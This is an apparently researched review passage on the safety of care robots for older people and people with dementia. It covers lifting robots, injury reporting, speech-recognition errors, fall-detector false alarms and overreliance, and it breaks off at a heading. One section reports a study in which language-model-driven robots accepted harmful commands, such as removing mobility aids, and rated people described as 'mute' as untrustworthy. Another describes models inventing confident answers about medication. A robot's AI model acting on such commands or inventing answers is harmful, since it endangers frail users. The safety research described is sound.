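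The same study helps explain why Hug has spread slowly. In a home that had used it for over two years, staff relied on it for about 60 of every 62 transfers. In a home that had just received it, staff used it for 13 of 74 transfers in the second week, and six of those 13 needed more than one carer. Transfers at that stage took 4.6 minutes on average, compared with 1.5 minutes in the experienced home, or 2.4 including fetching the machine and putting it away. Lifting someone by hand usually takes less than a minute.

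Staff in the experienced home thought new users needed at least two weeks of training before they could use Hug safely. The home that Wright studied had given up on it within days. Even after six weeks, staff in the newly equipped homes hadn't mastered getting the person's weight properly onto the support pad. The study included only ten residents, and injuries weren't among its main measures, so it can't show how dangerous this learning period is. It does suggest that a home would be unwise to introduce Hug during a staff shortage, although that is probably when homes most want it.

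### Injuries from the nearest devices

Hoists, the obvious comparison for a lifting robot, also injure people. NHS England (2019) warned hospitals and care providers that the UK device regulator had received 78 reports of such problems, including three deaths and nine severe injuries. One patient fell out of a sling, fractured both ankles and later died. Staff had not followed the correct procedure. FDA's *Patient lifts*, the American regulator's guidance, also describes deaths and head injuries after falls from lifts, but notes that proper use makes injuries less likely for both patients and carers. To be worth having, a lifting robot therefore has to be safer than a hoist, or than two tired people lifting by hand, but it doesn't have to be perfectly safe.

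Harm from robots that help people practise walking is better documented, because researchers usually run the sessions. *Occurrence and Type of Adverse Events* (Bessler, Prange-Lasonder and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 50 studies of stationary gait trainers, which hold a patient in a harness while motors move the legs or feet. Between 8% and 13% of the 985 participants had an adverse event. There were more than 169 events, mostly sore or damaged skin and discomfort under the straps and harness.

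The most serious injury was a broken shin bone. The patient, who had an incomplete spinal cord injury, had completed 18 sessions without incident but complained of pain at the front of the knee at the start of the next. A later scan showed low bone density, though not low enough to have excluded the patient from training. Bessler and colleagues suspect that many injuries to bones and joints happen when the robot's joints don't line up with the person's. The leg and the machine then turn around slightly different points, which strains the joint or drags the cuff across the skin.

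Care robot users could be at greater risk than these patients, whose average age was around 50. Older people often have thinner bones and skin, and some have lost feeling in their legs. Many of the studies detected harm by asking patients or waiting for them to complain, which works less well for people who can't explain where it hurts. On the other hand, gait trainers strap a person in and move their legs repeatedly, which most care robots don't do.

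Wearable walking robots provide some of the clearest examples of robots causing falls. In one study covered by the review *Gait speed using powered robotic exoskeletons after spinal cord injury*, two participants fell three times in total over six days of training because of programming errors. An overhead tether, which few private homes have, caught them. A third participant fell more than ten times because of faulty crutches. In another study, *Locomotor training using an overground robotic exoskeleton in long-term manual wheelchair users*, doctors found fractures in both of one participant's heel bones after three sessions, although the cause was uncertain.

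Robotic walkers and canes will inherit the problems of ordinary ones. Restrepo, Mali and colleagues (2024), in *Defective Assistive Device Involvement in Older Adult Emergency Department Visits*, estimated that defective devices led to 10,974 emergency visits by older Americans between 2016 and 2020, 4,586 of which ended in hospital admission. Walkers were involved in 70% of the cases and wheelchairs in 4%.

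The word "defective" is used broadly in these figures. Restrepo and colleagues attributed about three quarters of the cases to design failure, and their examples of injuries include a 98-year-old woman whose walker caught on the carpet, which some readers would call an accident. The researchers also extrapolated their national estimate from at most a few hundred short hospital notes. *Safety Concerns in Mobility-Assistive Products for Older Adults* similarly complains that American injury data describe the injury but include little about how it happened. Still, whether the walker broke or caught on something makes little difference to a person with a broken hip. A motor would add new kinds of failure, such as rolling forward when the user wants to stop.

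### Robots that share the floor

Documented cases of people tripping over or colliding with mobile care robots are hard to find. *介護ロボットを安全に使うためのポイント集* (2021), a government-funded safety guide from Mitsubishi Research Institute (三菱総合研究所), collected near misses from Japanese care homes that were already keen users of robots. It says that cases are still few.

A person with dementia may forget that a robot is there and trip on its base if it is low enough to catch a foot. People who lose their balance also grab whatever is nearest. A slim robot on wheels may roll away or fall on them, whereas a heavy armchair would probably hold them.

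Some engineers are building robots to catch people as they fall. *Mobile Robotic Balance Assistant (MRBA)* (Li, Foo and colleagues, 2023) describes a machine from Singapore that combines a walking aid with a powered wheelchair. It follows its user through everyday activities and supports their pelvis if they lose their balance. It is meant for homes and public places, unlike the gait trainers in rehabilitation centres. *Development and control of a robotic assistant walking aid* (Naderer, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a design from an Austrian and South Korean team in which the user wears a motion sensor that detects leaning forwards, backwards or sideways. A robotic arm then pushes or twists the user back towards an upright posture.

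A robot designed to stop falls has a fraction of a second to distinguish a fall from a person bending down. If it reacts too late, the person falls anyway, and if it reacts to a false alarm, it shoves a frail person who was steady. Making the sensor more sensitive reduces the first error but increases the second, so a count of successful catches means little without a count of false alarms. Even a robot that catches every staged fall in a laboratory might not reduce broken hips at home, where people may take more risks because they trust it. Testing this would require a trial that compares the number of falls over several months with and without the robot.

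### When a language model accepts a harmful command

Some newer robots use a language model to turn a spoken request into actions. In SayCan, a well-known method, the model estimates how likely each of the robot's available actions is to advance the request, but not whether fulfilling the request would hurt anyone.

Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, tested several highly rated models on requests in ordinary language. All of them failed, accepting dangerous or unlawful instructions, including ones to take away people's mobility aids. In a separate test for discrimination, models labelled people described as "mute" untrustworthy, but not those described as "able-bodied". This is worrying for people who can no longer speak because of dementia, since a robot might give less weight to what they do manage to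 communicate.

These models are now at least two years old, and current ones may well refuse more of these requests. The test also looked only at the models' responses, and no walkers were actually taken away. Obviously cruel commands are easier to refuse than well-meant requests that could cause harm. For example, a daughter might ask the robot to clear the hallway before visitors arrive, and the robot might put her father's walker in a cupboard. A filter for violent requests wouldn't prevent this, because the robot has to know that he needs the walker to reach the toilet at night. Azeem and colleagues argue that robots should run on language models only where a thorough risk assessment shows that it is safe. A care home could start with a simple fixed rule that the robot never moves walkers, canes or wheelchairs unless a carer confirms it.

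### What the safety rules require

ISO 13482, from 2014, is the main international standard for personal care robots. It covers robots that do household tasks, physically assist a person or carry them. The manufacturer has to identify the hazards, including collisions, instability and wrong decisions by the robot. It should remove as many as it can through design, add protection against the rest, and tell users about any remaining risk. The standard is voluntary and excludes robots that count as medical devices.

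A rule that contact must be safe is hard to apply without an agreed limit on force. Bessler and colleagues noted in 2020 that researchers had mostly studied safe limits for collisions and had yet to define them for continuous contact during training. This gap matters a great deal for lifting, because a robot that carries someone presses on the same skin for a minute or more, whereas a collision lasts only an instant.

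The EU's new Machinery Regulation is binding and replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Manufacturers must assess a machine's risks over its whole working life, including risks from autonomous behaviour and from psychological stress during contact with people. If machine-learning software with "self-evolving" behaviour performs a safety function, an independent body must check it before sale. It is unclear how this rule applies to a robot like AIREC, whose software learned in a simulation and then stopped learning. Many lifting robots will also count as medical devices because they compensate for a disability, so a separate EU law with its own checks will apply to them too.

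The duty to report injuries falls mostly on companies. Under EU medical device law, a manufacturer must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 if someone has died or their health has unexpectedly and seriously worsened. American manufacturers of medical devices generally have 30 days. American nursing homes must also report deaths and serious injuries, within 10 working days, but a family looking after someone at home doesn't have to. A companion robot that isn't a medical device falls under consumer product law, which in Japan requires manufacturers and importers to report serious accidents to the government within 10 days.

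These deadlines start only when somebody finds out about an accident. Suppose a man with dementia trips over a robot at home and his wife finds him on the floor. He can't say what happened, and she may well assume that he simply fell. The manufacturer never hears about the accident, so it can't report it.

### Why a low number of reports proves little

Official counts can change sharply for reasons that have little to do with how many people get hurt. The FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle*, a public database, lists 438 reports about patient lifts without mains power in 2025 and 1,459 so far in 2026. Lifts are unlikely to have become more than three times as dangerous in a year. The totals can also include malfunctions that injured nobody, and the database doesn't record how many lifts were in use.

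In Japan, by contrast, reports fell by 60% from one year to the next. テクノエイド協会's *都道府県等を通じて、情報収集した事故及びヒヤリハット情報*, a tally by the country's Association for Technical Aids, contains 456 accidents and near misses with care equipment over two years, only 130 of them from the second year. Of the total, 160 involved wheelchairs and 40 involved systems that warn staff when a resident gets up or wanders off. Reporting is voluntary. In a July letter, テクノエイド協会's *「介護機器の安全利用に関する整理・報告・発信」について* (2026), the association asked prefectures to tell care providers about the collection.

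Published trials also have gaps. Bessler and colleagues had to exclude studies that didn't report whether any adverse events occurred. In the exoskeleton review, five of the 15 articles didn't report whether anyone had been hurt. *Clinical Application of Wearable Devices in Stroke Rehabilitation*, a newer review of 38 studies, found mostly mild harm, but researchers differed widely in how they looked for it.

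Investigators may also record an injury as the user's fault. テクノエイド協会's *福祉用具の安全な利用を推進するための調査研究事業 報告書* (2012) attributes about 60% of the serious accidents with care equipment reported in Japan to misuse, carelessness or a poor match between the person, the equipment and the home. That may be accurate, but manufacturers of products for people with dementia should expect some users to forget instructions, such as putting on a walker's brake, and have to design for that.

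Even if a robot's record of zero injuries is accurate, the risk could still be serious if the robot has been used only a small number of times. If no injury has occurred in *n* uses, the true injury rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). A lifting robot that completed 1,000 transfers without hurting anyone could still injure someone in as many as 3 of every 1,000, or roughly once every eight days at 40 transfers a day. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, a manufacturer would need about 300,000 transfers without an injury, and somebody would have to check on the person after each one.

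## Mishearing and wrong answers in robots that talk

A robot that only talks can still harm someone by giving a wrong answer about their medication. *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia* (Chan, Ng and Liu, 2026) reviewed 40 studies of robots and chatbots for people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment and their carers. Failed speech recognition was the most consistently reported technical problem. It is easy to overlook because a wrong answer leaves no visible injury and often sounds as confident as a right one.

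### From a question to a spoken reply

*It feels like hard work trying to talk to it* (Mathur, Zubatiy and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 78-year-old man with mild cognitive impairment asked a smart speaker, "Did I take my heart pill today?" A talking robot can fail at any of the steps needed to answer him: detecting that he is addressing it, working out when he has finished, turning the sound into text, composing a reply and speaking it.

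Many voice devices respond only after a wake word such as "Alexa", which the user has to remember. Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, had to exclude from their analysis two people with dementia who struggled so much with the wake word that few of their commands registered. A physical robot doesn't necessarily make this easier. Qiu, Liu and Hao (2026), in *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care*, describe a dementia care experiment that compared a smart speaker, a face on a tablet and a robot. People talked readily to all three, but the robot was more mentally demanding because they had to call it by name.

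A robot's microphone can pick up the television and other people in the room along with the user's voice. Distance and background noise matter more when the user speaks softly, as Cohn and colleagues found people with dementia tend to do.

The device usually treats a set length of silence as the end of a person's turn. If someone says "Did I take my" and stops to find the next word, a device with a short limit cuts them off and tries to answer the fragment. The system in *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (Viranda, Wang and colleagues, 2026) waits for three seconds, much longer than people normally leave between turns. The 80 older adults who tried it completed 473 sessions and generally found it easy to use, but the study wasn't designed to show whether it would suit people with mild cognitive impairment. The longer wait also delays every reply, and someone who hears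 nothing may assume that the device has failed and start again.

Next, speech recognition software transcribes his question, and a language model composes a reply. The model usually receives only the text, without the hesitation or the noise of the television. If the transcript says "hard pill" instead of "heart pill", a good model will probably infer the right word. But if "Did I take" becomes "Do I take", the question still makes sense. The model might truthfully reply that he takes the pill every day, and he could understand this as an instruction to take another one.

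Finally, the robot speaks the reply, normally in the same tone whether or not the transcript was reliable. A user with hearing loss may mishear even a correct answer. Unless the robot has a screen, the user has no written answer to look back at, and a person with a poor memory has to remember what the robot said until they reach the pillbox.

### Recognition errors in people with dementia

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate, which is (S + D + I) / N. S is the number of words the software replaced with others, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words the person said. Turning "Did I take my heart pill today?" into "Do I take my heart pill today?" is one error in seven words, or about 14%.

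Cohn and colleagues found almost exactly that average rate, 0.14, in people with mild cognitive impairment. They used two versions of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, to transcribe recordings of 83 older Americans reading commands to Amazon's Alexa. The rate was 0.32 for people with dementia and 0.12 for people without impairment, which was not reliably different from the rate for mild impairment. Whisper transcribed the dementia group's reminders about as accurately as everyone else's, but it did much worse on their commands for lights, music and other devices.

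The two versions of Whisper were small enough to run on a laptop, and the larger one made fewer errors, especially for people with dementia. Better software may therefore close some of the gap. However, Braun, Witzl and colleagues (2026), in *The PARLO Dementia Corpus*, still found a gap with a much larger version. They tested recordings of 208 German speakers, some healthy and others with mild cognitive impairment or mild to moderate dementia due to Alzheimer's disease. These were the large version's error rates on four of the tasks:

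| Task | No impairment | Mild cognitive impairment | Dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a story aloud | 5.0% | 8.2% | 15.2% |
| Describing a picture | 7.6% | 10.5% | 18.5% |
| Naming animals | 13.9% | 21.6% | 18.9% |
| Retelling the story from memory | 10.8% | 17.7% | 25.2% |

Reading aloud was the easiest task for Whisper, but people don't read to a companion robot. Retelling a story is closer to ordinary talk, and on that task Whisper got about one word in four wrong for people with dementia. An NVIDIA recogniser was slightly better than Whisper when people with dementia read aloud, but its error rate rose to 37.4% when they retold the story.

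Errors at home are probably more frequent than this. Braun and colleagues recorded people in quiet rooms and required adequate hearing and enough speech to do the tasks, while Cohn and colleagues excluded people with severe impairment. Strong accents and slurred speech cause further errors. In one Japanese nursing home study reviewed by Chan and colleagues, desktop robots had a word error rate of 0.778. That study dates from 2020, so the figure is weak evidence about current software. Residents still talked with the robots for nearly 13 minutes on average, so a long conversation can take place even when very little of it is transcribed correctly.

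The word error rate also counts all mistakes equally, however serious they are. Dropping "the" counts as one error, and so does mishearing "I didn't take it" as "I did take it".

Whisper also sometimes invents fluent phrases that nobody said, particularly during silence, because it generates a transcript by predicting likely words from the audio. Cohn and colleagues adjusted a setting partly to reduce this. The error rates above count an invented sentence as extra words, so they don't show how often Whisper invents text. The problem may affect people with Alzheimer's disease more because they pause more. *MEMOR-E* (Smaili, Sadikoglu and Senanayake, 2026) analysed transcripts of people describing a picture. Pause markers made up 1.48% of the text in transcripts from people with Alzheimer's disease, compared with 0.72% in the others.

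*WhisperD* (2025) reports that a version of Whisper trained on dementia speech outperformed the standard models. Cohn and colleagues suggest also adapting the software to each user with a few practice phrases. Since speech changes as dementia progresses, the user would have to repeat this exercise from time to time.

### Smart speakers in homes with mild cognitive impairment

A smart speaker listens and replies much as a talking tabletop robot does. In *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents*, Zubatiy, Mathur and colleagues (2027) look back on a series of American trials with Google Home speakers. Each household included a person with mild cognitive impairment and a care partner. Ten of these pairs had a speaker for ten weeks, and two more ten-week rounds brought the total to 26 pairs.

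The researchers set no tasks because they wanted to see what people would do with the speaker. They recorded 9,328 interactions, roughly five per household per day. Most were simple requests, such as asking for entertainment. When people with mild cognitive impairment benefited from personalised functions such as reminders, it was usually because their care partners had made this possible.

The team first took heavy use as a sign of success, but some of the heaviest users were unhappy. They had been repeating the same failed request, and each attempt counted as an interaction. The speakers recognized a limited set of commands, while older people tended to talk to them as they would to a person. When one user mentioned a 49th wedding anniversary and asked for gift ideas, the speaker replied, "I don't know how to help with that".

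The care partners dealt with most of these failures. They tended to take over the task themselves instead of continuing to teach the commands to someone who kept forgetting them. When they did get a function working, they described it as a relief. But many owners of companion robots live alone, with no care partner at home to rephrase the question.

Seven pairs then tried a medication system on the same speakers for 20 weeks. At set times, the speaker asked whether the person had taken their medicine. It could handle a few kinds of answer, such as "yes", "no" or "I don't remember". If the person didn't remember, it suggested checking the pillbox. Users liked the check-ins, and after four weeks they gave the system an average usability score of 85 out of 100.

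Mathur and colleagues classed 324 of 844 recorded exchanges with a speaker that gave medication reminders, or 38%, as breakdowns, meaning that the reply didn't meet the user's expectations or needs. Some breakdowns involved more than one problem. In 220, people expected the speaker to remember something from an earlier conversation, which it couldn't do. In 139, an explanation was missing, often after someone had asked why the reminder had come when they thought they had already taken the pill. The wording was unnatural or unhelpful in 126, and 68 involved problems with the flow of conversation. In one exchange, a man said that he had probably taken his medicine but would check with his wife, and the speaker offered to set a reminder.

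The 38% therefore mainly measures how little the system could remember or explain. It may leave out much simple mishearing, because the researchers set aside transcription errors as irrelevant when they cleaned the records.

People tried to fix these conversations by repeating themselves, using simpler words or asking someone else in the house. One care partner called this learning to "speak google". Many attempts failed because the speaker gave only scripted replies. The man who had asked about his heart pill complained that he wanted a yes or no, but the speaker kept telling him to rephrase the question. Rephrasing is hard for someone who may have forgotten his original wording.

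Some trials were less frustrating. In *Feasibility and Usage of a Virtual Assistant Device*, 52 cognitively impaired people who rarely left home tried an Alexa device with a screen. Their acceptance of it rose during the study, and they enjoyed using it for music, reminders and spiritual content. A mistake does little harm in most of these uses, since a person who hears the wrong song, for example, can ask again.

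### What language models changed

The speakers in these trials at least made it obvious when they failed. "I don't know how to help with that" is a useless reply, but nobody would mistake it for an answer. A language model, however, can respond to almost anything, including questions it has no means of answering.

When the man asks whether he has taken his heart pill, a model with no record of his medicines should say that it doesn't know. Current models often do. But a language model generates text that is likely to follow what came before, and a confident "Yes, you took it this morning" is a plausible reply to his question. Researchers call an invented statement like this a hallucination. Giving the robot a memory would solve the most common problem that Mathur and colleagues found, but it would also preserve errors. If the software misheard "no" as "yes" at breakfast, the robot could repeat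 the false record all day.

People who rely on a voice assistant may stop consulting the sources that could correct it. In *Digital Assistive Technology Acceptance and Use by Caregivers of Older Adults*, a carer says that asking a voice assistant about a medicine's purpose and side effects saves reading the instructions or asking a doctor. The carer would have been most likely to discover a wrong answer from those two sources.

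Qiu and colleagues describe a study in which Irfan and colleagues had Swedish older adults hold open-ended conversations with a system based on GPT-3.5. The system often interrupted participants, and its replies could be slow, repetitive or incoherent. It also made language errors and gave outdated information. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and newer models are far more coherent and can look up recent facts. But a better language model doesn't by itself prevent interruptions, which depend on how the system detects that someone has finished speaking.

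Adding a language model can also make a robot much easier to use. Qiu and colleagues report that Blavette and colleagues repeatedly revised a robot in a French geriatric day unit and added the language model Vicuna-13B. The robot's usability score rose from 47.9 to 69.3 out of 100, just above the usual benchmark of 68, and its acceptability score rose from 15.4 to 22.5 out of 30. It also failed less often to understand people. The team made other changes too, so the language model may not account for all of the improvement, but this is decent evidence that old scripted robots were worse.

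The evidence from longer conversations is weaker. A Canadian team added GPT-3.5 to a virtual companion for care home residents with dementia, and Chan and colleagues say that conversations became 18 times longer. That figure compares the scripted version's average session, 2 minutes 48 seconds, with the new version's longest, 53 minutes 50 seconds. The typical increase was presumably much smaller. Six of the ten residents who tried the new version said they would talk to it again, which is encouraging, but neither result shows that its answers were correct.

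People can prefer the less reliable version of a system. *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2025) tested a voice agent that interviewed people with cognitive impairment about their symptoms. Participants valued its patience and the lack of time pressure, and its assessments showed promising agreement with those of specialists. When the agent received its instructions one step at a time instead of the whole script at once, conversations felt more natural and participants were more satisfied, but the agent was less reliable at covering all the symptoms.

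In *Large language model-supported companion robots for loneliness in older people*, Satake (2026) studied how older people reacted to such a robot. Seventeen people tried it in focus groups in London, and eight outpatients with mild cognitive impairment in Osaka used it at home for a week. Participants thought it could support lonely people, but they cared a lot about its reply speed, its turn-taking and their control over it, and they noticed that its conversation had limited depth. The study examined whether people would accept the robot, not whether it made them less lonely, and a week is too short to show whether they would tolerate slow replies for months.

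### Safeguards and what they cost the user

The simplest safeguard is a fallback reply, a safe stock response used in place of a generated one when the software has low confidence in what someone meant. Qiu and colleagues mention a field trial in which many of the things users said got such a response. This is safer than an invented answer about medicine, but the user still has to work out what went wrong and try again, as with the old speakers. A fallback also can't catch errors made with high confidence, such as hearing "do" for "did".

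Confirmation can catch some of those errors. The robot might ask, "Do you want to know whether you've already taken your heart pill?" and wait for a yes. The user has to remember the original question, compare it with the robot's version and answer clearly. Someone who has lost track may say yes out of politeness, and the software can mishear the answer. Cohn and colleagues warn that people with cognitive impairment may not notice errors and that a long series of corrections adds to the mental effort. It would make sense to use confirmation only for matters like medicines and money, and to let the robot guess when somebody asks for a song.

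*You have interrupted me again!* favours clarification questions when the device has cut someone off. Asking only for the missing word spares the person from repeating the whole sentence, though they still have to remember what they were about to say. It also helps that a machine can repeat itself without getting impatient. In earlier research that the paper describes, carers appreciated a voice assistant that could give the same weather forecast 15 times in a row.

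Another approach is to detect mistakes from the user's immediate reaction, as *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions* (2024) suggests for voice assistants. This should work when someone says "No, that's not what I asked", but it wouldn't help a person who believes the wrong answer.

Developers can also restrict what the language model draws on. Qiu and colleagues describe a hospital robot that answered questions about arthritis using only approved hospital sources. The language model in the *MEMOR-E* robot dog is more restricted. It receives numbers instead of the person's words and recommends features from a short list, such as reminders and games, but Smaili and colleagues don't report a trial with users. Restrictions like these make invented medical advice less likely, but they also make the robot less able to chat about a person's life, which is much of the appeal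 of a companion. The robot can also still misunderstand a question and give an accurate answer, from an approved source, to one the user didn't ask.

A touchscreen or button avoids some speech recognition errors. In an Italian study of 20 older people with dementia, from Chan and colleagues' review, recognition problems reduced participants' trust in the system, but they responded well to its touchscreen. Text on a screen also stays visible after the robot stops talking. However, in a Spanish study from the same review, people had difficulty switching between speech and touch, especially those with mild dementia. A robot that suddenly asks for a tap after ten minutes of talking may therefore confuse people.

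Human review is probably the best way to find errors that the user can't. Cohn and colleagues propose that the software flag doubtful transcripts so that the user or a carer can listen to the recording later and correct them. The corrections would also help adapt the software to the user's voice. But this gives carers another job, and relatives may hear things the user said in private. Cohn and colleagues want the user to decide whether carers can listen, a decision that becomes harder as dementia progresses.

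A next-day review also comes too late to answer a question about today's heart pill, so the robot needs a better source than its own conversations. One care partner in the medication study suggested a pillbox that could signal when someone had removed a tablet. Even this would show only that the tablet was out of the box, so the most honest reply might be, "The morning compartment is empty, but I can't tell whether you swallowed the pill." A person with mild cognitive impairment could probably understand that, but someone with moderate dementia may need another person to check.

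## Missed falls, false alarms and overreliance on the robot

When a fall detector misses a fall, it raises no alarm, and the person may stay on the floor until somebody comes in for another reason. *Robots in Nursing Homes* (Malinsky, McNicoll and Gravenstein, 2025) reports that 78% of older people who fall need help getting up, and that a long wait can lead to dehydration, infection and muscle breakdown. False alarms also do harm, because staff who keep answering them may be slow to answer a real one.

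### How a detector decides

Wearable detectors measure movement, usually with an accelerometer in a band or bracelet. Other detectors use sensors in the floor, bed or wall, or a camera that estimates the person's posture. Software turns the signal into one or more scores, such as how fast the body moved downwards or how hard it hit the floor, and raises an alarm when the scores pass a threshold.

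Falls are hard to distinguish from ordinary movements because their sensor readings overlap. Dropping heavily into an armchair can produce accelerometer readings similar to those of a fall, while sliding slowly off the edge of a bed may barely register. A threshold low enough to detect the slide also sets off an alarm for the armchair, and raising it to prevent that false alarm means missing the slide.

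A fall detector that requires two sensors to agree can miss falls that one of them has picked up. The system in *Vision–Floor Sensor Fusion for Non-Wearable Indoor Fall Detection* combined a camera with floor sensors and confirmed a fall only with evidence from both. It missed eight staged falls. In four, the person collapsed too slowly to reach the thresholds for speed and impact, and in the other four, the person landed partly or wholly outside the area with floor sensors. The camera had classified the person's posture correctly in all eight, so a camera-only alarm might have caught them, though it would presumably have raised more false alarms.

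Two measures describe the trade-off between missed falls and false alarms. Sensitivity is the share of real falls that the detector catches, TP / (TP + FN), where TP is the number of falls detected and FN the number missed. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, TP / (TP + FP), where FP is the number of false alarms. Designers often put sensitivity first. *Exploring the Feasibility of Fall Detection Using Bluetooth Low Energy Channel Sounding* does so on the grounds that missing a fall is worse than raising an occasional false alarm. That is reasonable for any single fall, but whether false alarms stay occasional depends on how rare falls are.

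### Why nearly all the alarms can be false

Malinsky and colleagues cite an average of 1.7 falls per nursing home resident per year. A home with 50 residents would therefore have 85 falls a year, or about 0.23 a day. If its detector caught 95% of them and raised one false alarm per resident every ten days, staff would get about 0.22 real alarms and 5 false ones a day. That is roughly 23 false alarms for every real one, or a precision of about 4%.

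The first row of this table is that example. The other rows use invented figures to show what might happen if the home raised the threshold.

| Falls detected | False alarms per resident | False alarms per day in the home | Share of alarms that are real | Falls missed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | One every 10 days | 5 | 4% | 4 |
| 80% | One every 40 days | 1.25 | 13% | 17 |
| 60% | One every 200 days | 0.25 | 36% | 34 |

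Even in the last row, most alarms are false, and the detector misses 34 falls a year. A better detector could improve both figures at once. But for half of its alarms to be real while detecting 95% of falls, it could raise only about one false alarm per resident every 226 days.

### Detectors outside the laboratory

Published accuracy figures are often much better than this, mainly because of how researchers test the devices. *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia*, a 2026 review, describes two wearable systems that reached 100% accuracy on simulated falls. But most developers of wearable systems tested them on healthy volunteers who fell on purpose. A young volunteer falling onto a mat probably moves quite differently from a frail person whose legs give way.

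The choice of measure can also mislead. *The evolution of trends and technology in wearable sensors* reviewed 89 studies of fall detection in people with neurodegenerative diseases. In 53 of them, the researchers reported specificity, the share of non-falls that the detector correctly ignores, but only three gave a false positive rate. A detector makes many decisions an hour, so even a small error rate per decision can produce many false alarms. *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning* describes a detector with a specificity of 95.5% that raised more than five false alarms an hour. The most promising method in that paper caught over 80% of real falls but still raised a false alarm every two hours.

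Fall detectors have done much worse on real falls than in the laboratory. In 2012, *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls* reported that algorithms with good laboratory results caught an average of only 57% of real falls, and that about a fifth of their alarms were real. *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* describes a wearable system that raised no false alarms in nearly 29 hours with five young adults. Nine long-term care residents then wore it for 214 hours in total. It caught the only fall, but one fall is far too few to show how many it would miss. It also raised ten false alarms, about one per resident per day of wear, which is ten times the rate in the worked example.

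*Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection*, a recent study of people with Parkinson's disease and similar disorders, found that the AI system detected 39 of 74 falls (53%), while the facility's usual reports recorded only 21. This is a strong argument for using even an imperfect detector, since ordinary care missed most of the falls.

After the team updated the system partway through the study, it detected 68% of falls, up from 40%, but the share of its alarms that were real fell from about 52% to 42%. Both changes could be partly due to chance, because a few people accounted for many of the falls.

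The precision of around 45% is far higher than the 4% in the worked example mostly because the patients fell so often. They had 74 falls in 267 days of observation. If each of those days covered one patient, the average nursing home resident would take more than 40 years to fall as many times. The system raised about 47 false alarms over the same period, or about one every six days. At those rates, the 50-resident home would get nearly nine false alarms a day and one real alarm every eight days, so only about 1.4% of its alarms would be real. A manager therefore can't expect a detector to have the same precision in one ward as in another.

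### What staff do with the alarms

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond more slowly, or not at all, after many false alarms. Malinsky and colleagues say that pressure-sensor alarms alone don't appear to reduce falls and that many nursing homes have stopped using them.

In *Mobilisation Alarm Use in Hospitals and Alignment With Person‐Centred Practice*, a nurse who heard several alarms at once felt a strong need to answer them all but couldn't leave her current task. She said this could "render you immobile", and that in all the buzzers and tasks "you forget the patient". The 12 nurses in *Nurses’ experiences of using falls alarms in subacute care* complained mainly about noise and technical limits. The alarms woke the patient being monitored and other people on the ward. Tired people are less steady, so a false alarm at night might make a fall the next day more likely.

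Many staff want the alarms anyway. *How Staff, Patients, Residents and Families Perceive Mobilisation Alarms for Preventing Falls* mentions an analysis of 67 nurses' reflections after a fall, in which alarms were by far the most common suggestion for preventing another. Staff found alarms more useful when everyone had to respond, regardless of whose patient it was. Requiring everyone to respond seems a sensible rule for a care home, and it doesn't require new equipment.

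Evidence that the devices reduce falls is weak. *Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults*, a 2025 review of hospitals and long-term care, found no reliable reduction in falls or injuries, although one study reported 1.6 fewer falls a month. Counting falls is a slightly unfair test of a device that reacts only after someone has fallen. The time people spend on the floor would be a better measure of its value.

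Better sensors may help prevent falls. *Falls and Nursing Workload in Hospitalized Older Adults With Delirium* compared two devices that warn when a patient is leaving the bed, a radar device and a contact mat. Falls were three to four times as frequent with the mat, and the radar gave fewer warnings a day. There were few falls, so the true difference could be much smaller, but the result suggests that alarms can be reduced without increasing falls.

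Malinsky and colleagues plan to use a patrolling robot instead of a fixed sensor. It would carry an infrared camera from room to room during evening and night shifts in three dementia units with 110 residents. When it detected a fall, a tablet at the nurses' station would ring. Staff could then look through the camera and talk to the resident, so they could identify a false alarm without walking down the corridor.

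However, the robot would visit most rooms only once or twice an hour, and the rooms of frequent fallers two or three times. Someone who fell just after it left could wait up to an hour for it to return. The robot is also supposed to ask frequent fallers to sit down when they try to get up, but it would rarely be in the room when they do. The 2025 paper describes a plan and reports no results. Malinsky owns stock in the company developing the robot.

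### Why a trust score can't measure overreliance

Alarm fatigue leads people to reject a system's correct warnings. The opposite mistake is to follow it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured these errors through people's decisions. Both can be written as rates:

- Overreliance = wrong advice followed / all wrong advice given
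- Underuse = right advice rejected / all right advice given

Suppose a robot gives two women 100 medication reminders each, 90 right and 10 wrong. One follows the 90 right reminders and rejects the 10 wrong ones. The other follows 80 of the right reminders and all 10 wrong ones. Both follow 90 reminders and might give the robot 6 out of 7 for trust. But the first woman makes no mistakes, while the second has an overreliance rate of 100% and an underuse rate of 11%. The second woman takes her medicine at the wrong time ten times and misses it ten times, which an average trust score would not show.

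In an experiment reported in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants followed an automated adviser 74.6% of the time when it was right and 68% of the time when it was wrong. They relied on it too much and could hardly tell good advice from bad. Their trust ratings accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in how often they followed the advice (a correlation of 0.45).

*Supporting detection of hostile intentions* reports that people agreed with an automated aid 87% of the time overall and 71% of the time when it was wrong. When the aid gave explanations, average trust rose from 5.03 to 5.49 out of 7, but people followed its wrong recommendations just as often. A company that measured only trust would probably count the explanations as a success.

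### Two experiments with faulty robots

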